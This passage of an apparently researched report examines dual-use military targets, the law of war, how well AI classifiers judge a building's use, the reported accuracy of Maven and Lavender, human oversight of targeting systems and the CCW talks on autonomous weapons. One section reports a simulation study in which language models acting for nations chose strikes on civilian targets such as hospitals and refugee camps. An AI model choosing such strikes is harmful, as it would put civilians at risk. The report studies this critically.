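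Hathaway and colleagues cite a study that identified 223 Russian strikes on Ukrainian power infrastructure between October 2022 and April 2023. After a later attack on a power station near Kyiv, President Putin said that such strikes directly affected Ukraine's military industry. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants over the grid attacks for a former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and three senior officers, none of whom has stood trial. The court announced that even where an installation may have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive. The judges therefore did not have to decide the status of every substation, and the warrants include no count of misclassified ones.

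On 2 April 2026, the United States destroyed the B1 bridge at Karaj, near Tehran, after extensive threats against Iranian bridges and power stations. Discussing the attack in the Lieber Institute article, Lattimer notes that former senior US military lawyers would judge each part of a country's infrastructure separately, so the legality of bombing the bridge depends on evidence about its own military role.

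Lattimer also argues that a genuine military purpose may not make an attack lawful. The International Criminal Court has held that an operation can be a criminal attack on civilians even if it was also aimed at a legitimate military objective and harming civilians was not its main aim. An army that destroyed a bridge both to delay troops and to frighten the population could not justify the attack by its military purpose alone. A court may never examine the Karaj strike, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court.

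These cases have no agreed correct label against which to test a machine's accuracy, because the label depends on the legal definition used. Scoring systems under both a broad and a narrow definition, and reporting both results, would be more useful than leaving these objects out, because they include some of the infrastructure that armies most want to attack.

### Whether the "dual-use" label has widened what armies attack

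Hathaway and colleagues see these disputes as part of a long expansion of what armies consider fair to attack. Most accounts trace the targeting of dual-use objects to the 1991 campaign against Iraq's electricity and bridges. The practice spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States fought groups that lived among civilians and sometimes governed them. Fighters and residents shared water, roads, banks and buildings, so almost anything could have some military connection.

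Hathaway and colleagues assembled a dataset of American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018, using military press releases, casualty reports and on-the-ground reporting. The targets included water and medical facilities, schools, banks, prisons, homes, bridges and oil wells. Hathaway and colleagues argue that calling such places "dual-use" has made them suspect and accustomed the public to their destruction, even when their military use was minor or poorly documented. They want armies to collect better information about dual-use objects before attacking, and propose changes to clarify the law. Khan, a co-author, took no part in writing the proposals because she is a journalist.

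Defenders of the binary rule agree that "dual-use" is a misleading label, but deny that the targets are new. Alcala and Nasu argue in their Lieber Institute article that armies have long treated oil refineries and other enemy infrastructure as military objectives, often because of how the enemy might use them later. On this view, a careless commander who skips either part of the definition of a military objective has broken the existing rule, so a new category of objects would not have helped.

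Hathaway and colleagues concede that many of the objects now called dual-use have always been lawful targets, and they write only that the label "appears" to have reduced inhibitions. Their evidence shows a wide range of targets, but it cannot easily separate the label's influence from the effect of fighting ISIS in cities, which might have led an army to bomb many of the same buildings even if it had never used the term.

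Their practical point still holds despite this objection, because a busy reviewer, like software, can mistake the label "dual-use" for a decision that the object is a lawful target. The binary rule protects a bank or a bakery only if someone has examined what it contributes to military action and what destroying it would achieve. Recording the evidence for both parts of the definition would satisfy Alcala and Nasu and give Hathaway and colleagues much of the information they want armies to collect.

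### What a machine would learn from past target lists

Developers may use past target lists to train software to recognise the military use of buildings, because the lists pair images and intelligence with official judgments. Those judgments reflect what analysts believed at the time. Software that reproduced them perfectly would repeat the analysts' mistakes, and a test against the same lists would count those mistakes as correct answers.

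Suppose an archive contains 1,000 attacked sites, all labelled as military objectives, but 100 of them were civilian, the rate suggested by the visits to strike sites in Iraq. If the army discovers and corrects only one mistake in 31, it will change about three labels. Software that copied the original analysts exactly would then agree with the corrected archive 99.7% of the time, but only 90% of the sites it called military would be military objectives.

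Some corrections would not change the label. The coalition's amended description of the former boarding school near Raqqa still presented it as a militant site, so a developer who imported that record would teach the software to classify a building full of displaced families as a military objective.

The lessons would vary with the kind of mistake.

| Entry in the archive | What software could learn from it |
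|---|---|
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, listed as an arms agency | To associate the features of an embassy with arms trading |
| Amiriyah shelter, listed as a command centre | That fences, camouflage and guards indicate a headquarters, even though a shelter may have them too |
| Razzo family homes in Mosul, listed as an ISIS site | That men opening a gate for cars indicate military use |
| School in Minab, listed as part of a naval base | That a painted playground is compatible with a naval base |
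| Iraqi power stations, listed as strategic targets | That power stations in general are military objectives |

Training the software on the last entry would build in a contested legal position, even if every fact in the file were correct. An ally that defines military objectives more narrowly could adopt that position unknowingly by buying the system.

An archive of attacks also lacks good examples of civilian objects. To learn to tell military substations from civilian ones, software needs records of substations that analysts suspected, investigated and decided to spare. No-strike lists would supply some civilian examples, but hospitals and embassies are mostly too easy to tell apart from military sites. Records of doubtful sites that analysts rightly spared, such as warehouses, would be more useful, but an army may not have kept any.

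Developers could repair some of these faults by using only sites that investigators had visited, dating each label, including rejected targets and leaving out sites whose legal status was disputed. The resulting dataset would be far more reliable but much smaller, since every site would need an investigation like the one near Raqqa. It would also over-represent places that investigators could reach after the fighting.

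Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the paper by Devitt and colleagues, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies current military work "can speed up that type of error". He added that armies rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. One such feature could compare every site on a target list with recent images and alert an analyst when a site's use appears to have changed. It would not need to learn from past strike decisions. In Minab, it could have detected the sports field and the painted walls without information about the Revolutionary Guards' intentions. It could not detect a change that took place entirely indoors.

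## How well machines can tell what an object is used for

Software that selects dual-use objects as targets has to find an object in its sensor data, identify its type, and determine whether an army is using it. For example, it might detect fenced equipment in a satellite image and classify it as a substation. It would then have to determine whether the electricity goes to a barracks or a housing estate. Vestner describes computer vision that already finds objects and identifies their type, and expects armies to start quantifying an object's contribution to military action too. Researchers have published many tests of how well software finds and identifies objects, but apparently none of how well it determines military use.

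Even naming what is in an image is noticeably harder than finding it. *GeoVision Labeler* (Hacheme, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) treats the presence of buildings in a satellite image as a yes-or-no question. To sort images into many types of place, the system first groups similar types, picks a group, and then chooses a type within it.

### Naming buildings from satellite images

The public test closest to the problem comes from disaster relief, where rescuers need to know whether a damaged building is a home or a hospital. In *DisasterInsight*, Tehrani, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, on satellite images taken before and after fires, floods, earthquakes and storms. The models had to assign each building one of eight functions: residential, commercial, educational, medical, government or emergency, industrial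 or utilities, religious or cultural, and recreational.

| Model | Buildings labelled correctly | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.9% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 91.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training | 93.3% | 37.0% |
| TEOChat, a satellite-image model | 84.6% | 23.7% |
| TEOChat with extra training | 93.3% | 24.0% |

The two columns differ so much because most of the buildings are homes. Macro-F1 gives every function equal weight, however rare it is. For each function, testers combine the share of real examples that the model found with the share of its labels that were correct:

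F1 = 2 × share found × share correct / (share found + share correct)

Macro-F1 is the average of a program's scores on each function. Suppose 93 of every 100 buildings are homes and a program calls everything a home. It labels 93% of the buildings correctly, but its macro-F1 is about 12% because it scores zero on the other seven functions. TEOChat's extra training had a milder version of this effect, raising the share of correct labels by almost nine points but barely changing macro-F1.

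Rare building types, such as clinics, matter most in war, but Tehrani and colleagues found that models often confused them with more common ones. Showing the models more of a building's surroundings did not consistently help, and adding radar images did not solve the problem.

A classifier can also do much worse in places or years that its training images represent poorly. *WILDS* (2021), by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, measured this by having models classify 62 types of building and land use. The standard model was right about 60% of the time on images from the years it had trained on, 53% on later images, and only 32% on later images from Africa. Models have improved greatly since then, but *OmniEarth* (2026), which compared 19 models on 28 satellite-image tasks, still found weaknesses in fine detail, reasoning and robustness.

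The categories in *WILDS* include both "electric substation" and "military facility", but each image has only one correct label. The correct label for an ordinary-looking substation that supplies a barracks is "electric substation", so a model could get a perfect score without detecting the military use.

### Why labels for military use are scarce

*DisasterInsight* has no military category. Its industry and utilities class groups power plants with warehouses, factories and petrol stations, and its labels don't identify a facility's customers.

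Reliable labels are hard to get even for civilian functions. Tehrani and colleagues took theirs from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. Of the 54,862 buildings in the test portion of the original image collection, 30,250 matched something on the map, but only 7,879, or 14% of the total, had a usable description of their function. The matching rule accepted a map entry that covered as little as a tenth of the building, or one whose centre lay within ten metres. The researchers also used the map as it stood when they downloaded it, which could be years after the satellite image was taken. This gap is tolerable in a study of disaster relief, but in targeting, an outdated label contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

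Public maps don't show when a battalion moves into a factory, because the battalion tries to hide and the army looking for it keeps its evidence secret. The building may be destroyed before investigators arrive. Armies may have run classified tests with better labels for how buildings are used, but a legal reviewer in another country cannot examine them.

Researchers could build a public test after a war. A power company's records, for instance, might show which substations supplied barracks on particular dates. The researchers would give a model only the information an attacker could have had the day before each date, then compare its answers with the records. They would also need to include all the civilian substations in the area to make the base rate realistic.

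### Language models choosing from a list of targets

A different kind of test measures which targets a model chooses when it already knows what they are. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for opposing nations. On each of 14 turns, a nation took three actions from a list of 30. The list included 15 strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The dual-use targets were a bridge, a telecoms hub, a power facility, a port and a railway station.

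| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The models differed considerably in how often they struck civilian targets, which included a refugee camp and a hospital, but much less in how often they struck dual-use targets. Changing only the location of the scenario changed some of the results. Gemini 2.5 chose about 1.8 times as many dual-use strikes when Drinkall set the crisis in the Middle East as when it was in the South China Sea. A weapon that behaved like this could have a different error rate in each region for reasons unrelated to the targets.

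The dual-use figures are not error rates, because a strike on a bridge may be lawful. The civilian figures are closer to error rates, but they include strikes on a commercial airport, which could well have a military use in a real war. Since the list named every target, the test measured how readily the models chose strikes, not how well they recognised military use. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and the study has no human players for comparison. All three models are now old. The results are a reason to test any language model before it suggests targets, but they don't predict how often a current one would misclassify a power station.

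### What a confidence score is worth

Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the classifier is right, so that nine in ten of the objects it scores at 90% have the correct label. Testers check this by grouping answers with similar scores and comparing each group's score with its accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives 600 objects a score of 90% and labels 486 of them correctly, or 81%. It gives another 400 objects a score of 60% and labels 240 correctly, or 60%. The gaps are nine points and zero, and their average, weighted by group size, is 5.4 points. Engineers call this average the expected calibration error.

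A classifier can be well calibrated and still be poor at distinguishing military objectives from civilian objects. In the invented region where 5% of substations are military objectives, a program that gave every substation a 5% chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone choose between them.

Calibration also tends to get worse when conditions change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues gradually degraded test images, for example by blurring them, and found that the classifiers became less accurate and their confidence scores less reliable. Adjusting the scores beforehand using ordinary images worked well for similar images but much less well for degraded ones. Combining several separately trained networks worked best on the degraded images. More recent satellite-image tests have focused on whether the labels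 are right. Tehrani and colleagues leave models that better account for uncertainty to future work.

A low confidence score can be useful if someone sees it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an invented case in which a submarine's software cannot tell whether a fishing boat is military or civilian. The software warns the operator, and a coloured overlay shows that the boat's harpoon raised the military score. The operator can see that a harpoon is no reason to treat a fishing boat as a warship.

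This safeguard works only when the software is unsure. If its training had linked harpoons strongly with warships, it might have scored the boat at 98% and given no warning. An autonomous weapon would have no operator to warn, so when unsure it could only hold its fire.

### Accuracy figures for Maven and Lavender

Public evidence from the field mostly concerns decision-support systems. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while the American Maven system was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures are now dated, and they measure how well a type of vehicle was identified rather than how well an object's use was judged.

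No newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public, and recent accounts mostly describe its speed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that before 2026, 20 people in the same corps used Maven to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the war on Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. If the number of targets increases tenfold and the share identified correctly stays the same, the number of wrong targets also increases tenfold.

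The best-known error rate is for Lavender, an Israeli system that assesses people. CIGI's *AI at War* summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. According to the investigation, about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong, but officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds.

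That 10% is the share of people Lavender marked who were marked wrongly, so the share correct is 90%. Applied to all 37,000, it would mean about 3,700 mistakes. It differs from the false positive rate, the share of unaffiliated people wrongly marked, which would be less than 0.2% if the system had assessed most of Gaza's population of roughly 2.2 million. The investigation's sources said the 10% came from a manual check of several hundred names. The check tested whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which is not enough to establish that someone is a lawful target.

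The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers, also states that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

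These replies dispute how officers used the system more than how accurate it was, and the military has not published an error rate of its own. Critics also question the input data. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) quotes findings that four Israeli digital tools relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

Another Israeli system, Gospel, is more relevant to dual-use objects because it reportedly recommends buildings and other structures as targets. No accuracy figure for Gospel appears to be public. The 10% error rate reported for Lavender is a poor substitute, since evidence about a person's contacts and movements is very different from evidence about who uses a building.

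### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A decision-support system with a high error rate can still be safe if its users reject the wrong suggestions. Their judgment can be impaired by automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine, or by algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust it even when it is right.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 similarly educated young people from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the correct answer was visible, an estimated 8.3% of cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, compared with 18.2% of the other group. Cadets were almost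 twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested.

The same study counted algorithm aversion in about 45% of the AI trials in both groups. That figure probably overstates distrust. It counts everyone who did not change their answer after correct advice, apparently including people who had been right from the start, judging by the number of trials. Kahn and colleagues also caution that some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

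Other experimental research found little sign of blind trust in AI recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting to study how people respond to its recommendations. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. A Carnegie Endowment account (2026), apparently of the same experiment, adds that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, but that giving participants more detailed information removed the difference.

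*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Australia in which trainee officers watched short videos and were asked to shoot only if the person on screen showed hostile intent. Some videos had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to 54 trainees who saw clear footage or to another 27 who saw blurred footage, but a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

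The Australian trainees made serious mistakes of their own. In one set of clear videos with wrong labels, their estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but 32% when he held an oddly shaped camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions. People who ignore a machine avoid its errors but also lose the benefit when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected its output.

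The aircraft and video tests did not involve judging a building's use, and participants could check the machine's answer against the picture. An analyst who receives a flagged substation may have only the system's summary of intercepted messages and traffic patterns, and nothing independent to check it against. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, in which the system filters out competing explanations and shows a single "best" target, so even a sceptical commander has no alternatives to compare.

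A reviewer's value depends on having information the machine lacks. Suppose a system flags 100 substations, of which 84 are military objectives. If a reviewer catches half of the 16 mistakes and wrongly rejects one in ten of the correct flags, about 90% of the remaining flags are correct. A reviewer with no independent information, who rejects flags more or less at random, leaves that share at about 84%.

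### How far better models could help

Machines will probably get better at this. In *DisasterInsight*, the larger and newer Qwen models were clearly better at naming functions than the oldest one, even without extra training. The extra training used only about 7,600 examples across 15 kinds of task. *Built Environment Reasoning from Remote Sensing Imagery Using Large Vision–Language Models* (2026) also found that general models did poorly on satellite images until its researchers trained them further on a limited amount of suitable data. The largest model tested in *DisasterInsight* has 30 billion parameters, so today's strongest models could probably do better.

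Software can also look at the same place repeatedly, which few analysts have time to do. In *DisasterInsight*, extra training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about changes between two images from 44% to almost 90%. Those changes were mostly visible damage, but a change in use, such as a new tenant in an office block or a new customer on a power line, may leave no visible trace.

Combining sources has the greatest potential. In the invented region of 1,000 substations, 50 are military objectives, so the odds that a given substation is military are 1 to 19. Suppose a clue is present at 70% of the military substations and 10% of the civilian ones. Because the clue is seven times as common at military substations, finding it multiplies the odds by seven, to 7 to 19, or a 27% chance. Finding a second, independent clue of the same strength raises the chance to 72%, and a third raises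 it to 95%.

A system that required all three clues would flag about 17 of the 50 military substations and one civilian one. No clue is reliable alone, so software has an advantage in being able to search several databases at once. But the multiplication works only if the clues are independent. If all three came from the same informant, the chance that a flagged substation was military would still be about 27%, but a system that treated the clues as independent would report 95%. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, several checks shared the same mistake.

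Useful evidence about military use would mostly come from somewhere other than a picture of the object.

| Object | What an image can show | What else would indicate military use |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Equipment, guards, nearby barracks | A map of the grid and records of how much power each line carries |
| Bridge | Vehicles crossing at that moment | Repeated military traffic, movement orders |
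| Phone tower | Antennas and their direction | Whether military units send their traffic through it |
| Warehouse | Lorries and loading bays | Delivery records and the identity of the customers |
| Data centre | Size and cooling equipment | Contracts, or evidence of whose data the servers hold |

Armies can collect some of this information through intercepted communications, hacked records and informants, but each source has its own errors. A grid map may be years old, and a delivery record may list a company that sells to both soldiers and civilians. An enemy that learns which clues the system uses can also respond, for example by moving a headquarters onto a power line that mainly serves a hospital. A clue that was once seven times as common at military substations as at other ones might then be only twice as common, and three such clues would raise the chance that a substation is military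 to about 30% instead of 95%.

Evidence of military use would still resolve only one of the two parts of the legal test. To assess whether destroying a substation offers a definite military advantage, the system would also need information on whether the headquarters has a generator, how much fuel it holds, and how quickly engineers could reroute power from another line.

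## What states have accepted in the negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They have accepted that the law of war applies in full to these weapons and that complying with it requires human control and judgment, but they have not agreed on how often such a weapon may mistake a civilian object for a military objective. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

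### A group that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 1996 protocol on mines limits how many mines may fail to self-destruct. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision to hold informal expert meetings. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed in 2016. From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or something weaker.

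Each of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Under the consensus rule, an agreed text shows only that no government was willing to block it, and some may have wanted much more or much less. Türkiye, for example, was ready to accept the group's final report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

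### Which weapons the text covers

The chair, Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected possible elements in a draft called the rolling text. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, followed by drafts of the final report in July and September.

The December version of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The description includes systems that only damage objects, so it would cover a weapon that searched for unstaffed substations.

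A weapon can still fit the description when people set its target's characteristics in advance. The June version excludes weapons when people have determined the specific target, as Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). By September the exclusion also mentioned a "specific group of targets". According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained that the people responsible for the attack must have determined the group themselves. A particular enemy formation would count as such a group, but a category within which the system chooses its own targets would not.

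Suppose analysts load a weapon with the coordinates of 12 substations that they believe supply an air-defence headquarters. The substations are a specific group, so a weapon that strikes only those 12 probably falls outside the description of an autonomous weapon, even if the analysts are wrong about five of them. The same is probably true if software proposed the list and an officer approved it after a quick look. But a weapon programmed to find any substation with a military cable fits the description.

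The boundary therefore depends on who chooses the target, not on how reliable the choice is. The ordinary law of war would still govern mistakes like the one that led to the strike on the school in Minab.

### What the December draft would require

The December draft forbids the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It also forbids using any autonomous weapon when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Other clauses repeat the ban on directing attacks at civilian objects and permit the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with distinction, proportionality and precautions.

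These prohibitions would ban few classifiers by themselves. Even the system that was right about only 34% of the substations it flagged in the invented region was right 91% of the time near the front. A government could therefore argue that the system could be used lawfully somewhere, and the legality of each deployment would again depend on the existing rules.

The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says states should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. They should also prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and be able to deactivate it in time. None of these measures specifies which types of target to exclude, so an army could limit a weapon to electricity substations and still have to determine which ones serve the enemy.

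One measure comes closer to the ICRC's proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature. It would require states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which the draft does not define. If the term means the same as military objectives, a weapon may strike a substation that supplies a headquarters, but not if it covers only tanks, radars and similar equipment. The words "by nature" do not appear in the December draft, and a government that wanted to attack infrastructure would presumably choose the broader reading.

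Under the draft, states should test weapons, including through realistic simulations, so that operators and commanders understand the weapons' capabilities and limitations. States should also conduct legal reviews before deployment, and again when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies or selects targets. The draft does not set a minimum performance for passing any of these tests.

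### How the word "reliable" disappeared

According to Sari, the June version required a weapon's critical functions to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". The word "adequately" left this performance standard vague, but a legal reviewer could at least have asked an army what reliability it had measured and why it considered that adequate. Sari interpreted the wording to mean that an army could assign a verification task to a machine only if the operator could anticipate how the machine would perform and account for its performance afterwards.

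The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September 2026, the day before the group's last scheduled meeting. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said some delegations objected to terms in one paragraph because they had no agreed meaning in the law of war. The chair was apparently referring to these performance terms. Many other delegations considered the paragraph very important, so the chair had added an explanation of the terms.

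The first reactions were mostly favourable. Brazil called the draft a "landing zone" and opposed diluting it further. The United States also considered it a good basis for future work, but wanted the text to separate existing legal rules accurately from everything else. That request was reasonable, because the law of war contains no general rule that a weapon must be "reliable". Labelling the four terms as good practice would have been one way to meet it.

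American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. The Post reported that the two delegations removed the requirement for predictable and reliable operation, along with a provision for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human review was potentially an important safeguard for dual-use objects, because a reviewer with independent information can reject some of the machine's mistakes.

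Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the final report also dropped explainability, traceability, and references to design and development. That report kept a description of the weapons, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, and the statement that compliance requires human control and judgment.

When the chair presented the report the following week, the summary included a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This is a much weaker condition than reliability, because a commander might understand that a system will flag about 50 military substations and 95 civilian ones. The table applies some of the wording to that system.

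| Wording | Where it appeared | Effect on a system whose flags are 34% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of targets | December 2025 draft | None, unless the state excludes substations |
| Use only against "military objects" | December 2025 draft | Depends on what the phrase means |
| Adequately predictable | June 2026 draft | Little, because testers can predict how often it errs |
| Adequately reliable | June 2026 draft | Would probably rule it out, but sets no figure |
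| Use and effects can be understood | Final report, as the chair summarised it | None, if the commander knows the error rate |

The limit on target types probably remained in some form. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* notes that states had already agreed in 2023 that they should limit targets, duration and scope. The chair told delegates that part of the September draft followed the 2023 report.

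The December draft contains no numerical error rate. Sari's discussion of the June version doesn't mention one, nor does Human Rights Watch's account of the final changes. Fifteen delegations gave their first impressions of the September draft, and none asked for a figure or for targets to be limited to military objectives by nature. The chair had told them to be brief, so this is weak evidence of what they wanted. But no state appears to have proposed an error rate, so the deletion of "reliable" doesn't mean that governments considered and rejected a ceiling such as 5%.

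### What each government's position reveals

The United States favours voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, Jurist reports. It largely wants states to impose their own controls in line with the law of war, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). It helped remove "reliable", but more likely because it did not want an international text to require reliability than because it accepts unreliable weapons, since its own Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing. That directive may change. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released it by late September.

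Russia maintains that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Each army would then presumably decide what error rate to accept, within existing law. The delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, which implies a comparison with attacks by people, but gave no error rate for either.

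In a brief statement at the same meeting, China welcomed the group's report and supported the continued development of rules within the convention. This leaves room for new limits, but the statement does not mention misclassification. Israel reportedly opposed a timetable for a binding instrument. That position reveals even less, because a state could hold it while requiring strict national testing or very little testing.

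The United Kingdom wanted a text that was "legally and operationally sound", and future talks grounded in the law of war. It did not join an Irish-led statement in October calling for a strict negotiating mandate. These positions don't show how accurate it thinks a weapon should be. The closest indication of how much error it would tolerate is still the "substantial doubt" standard in its military manual, which gives no figure.

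The main bloc seeking a treaty consists of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria wants a protocol to draw a line between "the acceptable and the unacceptable", and has warned that different national approaches could undermine the law. This warning supports a common standard, but Austria did not propose an error rate as part of one.

Brazil joined Austria and Belgium in regretting that the chair had dropped an earlier paragraph, apparently the one against making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. Such a rule could keep an army from acquiring an unlawful weapon, but it would not set how many mistakes make a weapon unlawful. Mexico backed the bloc and the Irish-led statement. The reported proposals in both cases concerned how and when to negotiate, so they do not show what accuracy Mexico would require.

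In the positions described here, no government says how much misclassification it would tolerate. Support for a treaty does not establish that a government wants a lower error rate than the treaty's opponents do, because it may support binding rules to keep human control, and an opponent may still test its own weapons carefully.

### The November 2026 conference

Support for negotiations rose from just over 40 states to more than 70 during one week of talks in March, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By the middle of the November review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

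The Irish-led group of 50 states, which included France, Germany and Italy, wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol. The seven-state bloc also wanted negotiations to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a less ambitious proposal, for a binding protocol by 2028, gained majority support but weakened as the week went on. Løvold advocates a treaty, but quotes the successive versions in detail.

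The proposal was at first to "negotiate" a "protocol". By Thursday, some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" an "instrument or instruments" instead. On Friday, negotiators considered a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. Around 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to that phrase. By 3:30 a.m., the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer contained the phrase.

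The expert group's previous task was to list elements of an instrument. It now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. One government can still prevent the instrument from becoming law.

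Earlier in the week, delegates had discussed an instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Under that wording, supporters of a maximum false positive rate would have had to show that it was necessary, because it would be a new rule. The mandate that states adopted allows negotiators to consider such a limit but does not ask them to.

### Why governments may avoid a number

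Governments have not explained their silence on error rates, but one plausible motive is that a number would make violations easier to prove. An army that had to show only that its commander acted reasonably could defend a strike by pointing to urgency or poor intelligence. Those explanations would not help if the rule required 95% of an autonomous weapon's targets to be military objectives and the army's records showed 84%.

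Supporters of strict rules have a different reason to be cautious, since a 95% requirement could look like permission to strike one civilian object for every 19 military objectives. Even if governments kept the duty to verify each target, the public might remember only the tolerated 5%. The mine protocol's tolerance for failures lost support in much the same way.

Differences in military technology would also complicate a bargain. An army with detailed grid maps and intercepted messages might meet a limit on misclassification that a poorer army could not. The poorer state could see the limit as reserving autonomous weapons for rich states. The richer state might still refuse the limit if it expected an enemy to sign and then ignore it. These are possible incentives, and neither kind of state has put such a position on record.

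Even governments willing to accept a numerical accuracy requirement would need to agree on what counts as an error. Suppose a weapon strikes 100 refineries. Of these, 80 fuel the enemy's army and meet every other part of the legal test, 15 only earn export revenue that pays for the war, and five have no connection with it. Under the American reading, the revenue link is enough, so 95 of the targets are lawful. Under the majority reading, only 80 are. A 90% requirement would therefore permit the weapon under the American reading and forbid it under the majority reading, even though nobody disputes what any refinery does. Because the negotiations require consensus, either side could block a definition it disliked.

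The American delegate pointed out that the parties belong to different treaties and hold different legal views. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, reads the report's "must" clauses as applying to each state only according to its own existing obligations. Even a precise numerical limit on misclassification might therefore apply to different classes of object in different armies.

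### Checking a limit when the test data are secret

Outsiders can sometimes check whether mines meet the failure limits. If a clearance team knows how many mines an army laid, it can count those still live after the deadline. To check a classifier's error rate, outsiders would need the test sites, the true use of each site and the classifier's outputs, and an army would normally keep much of this secret.

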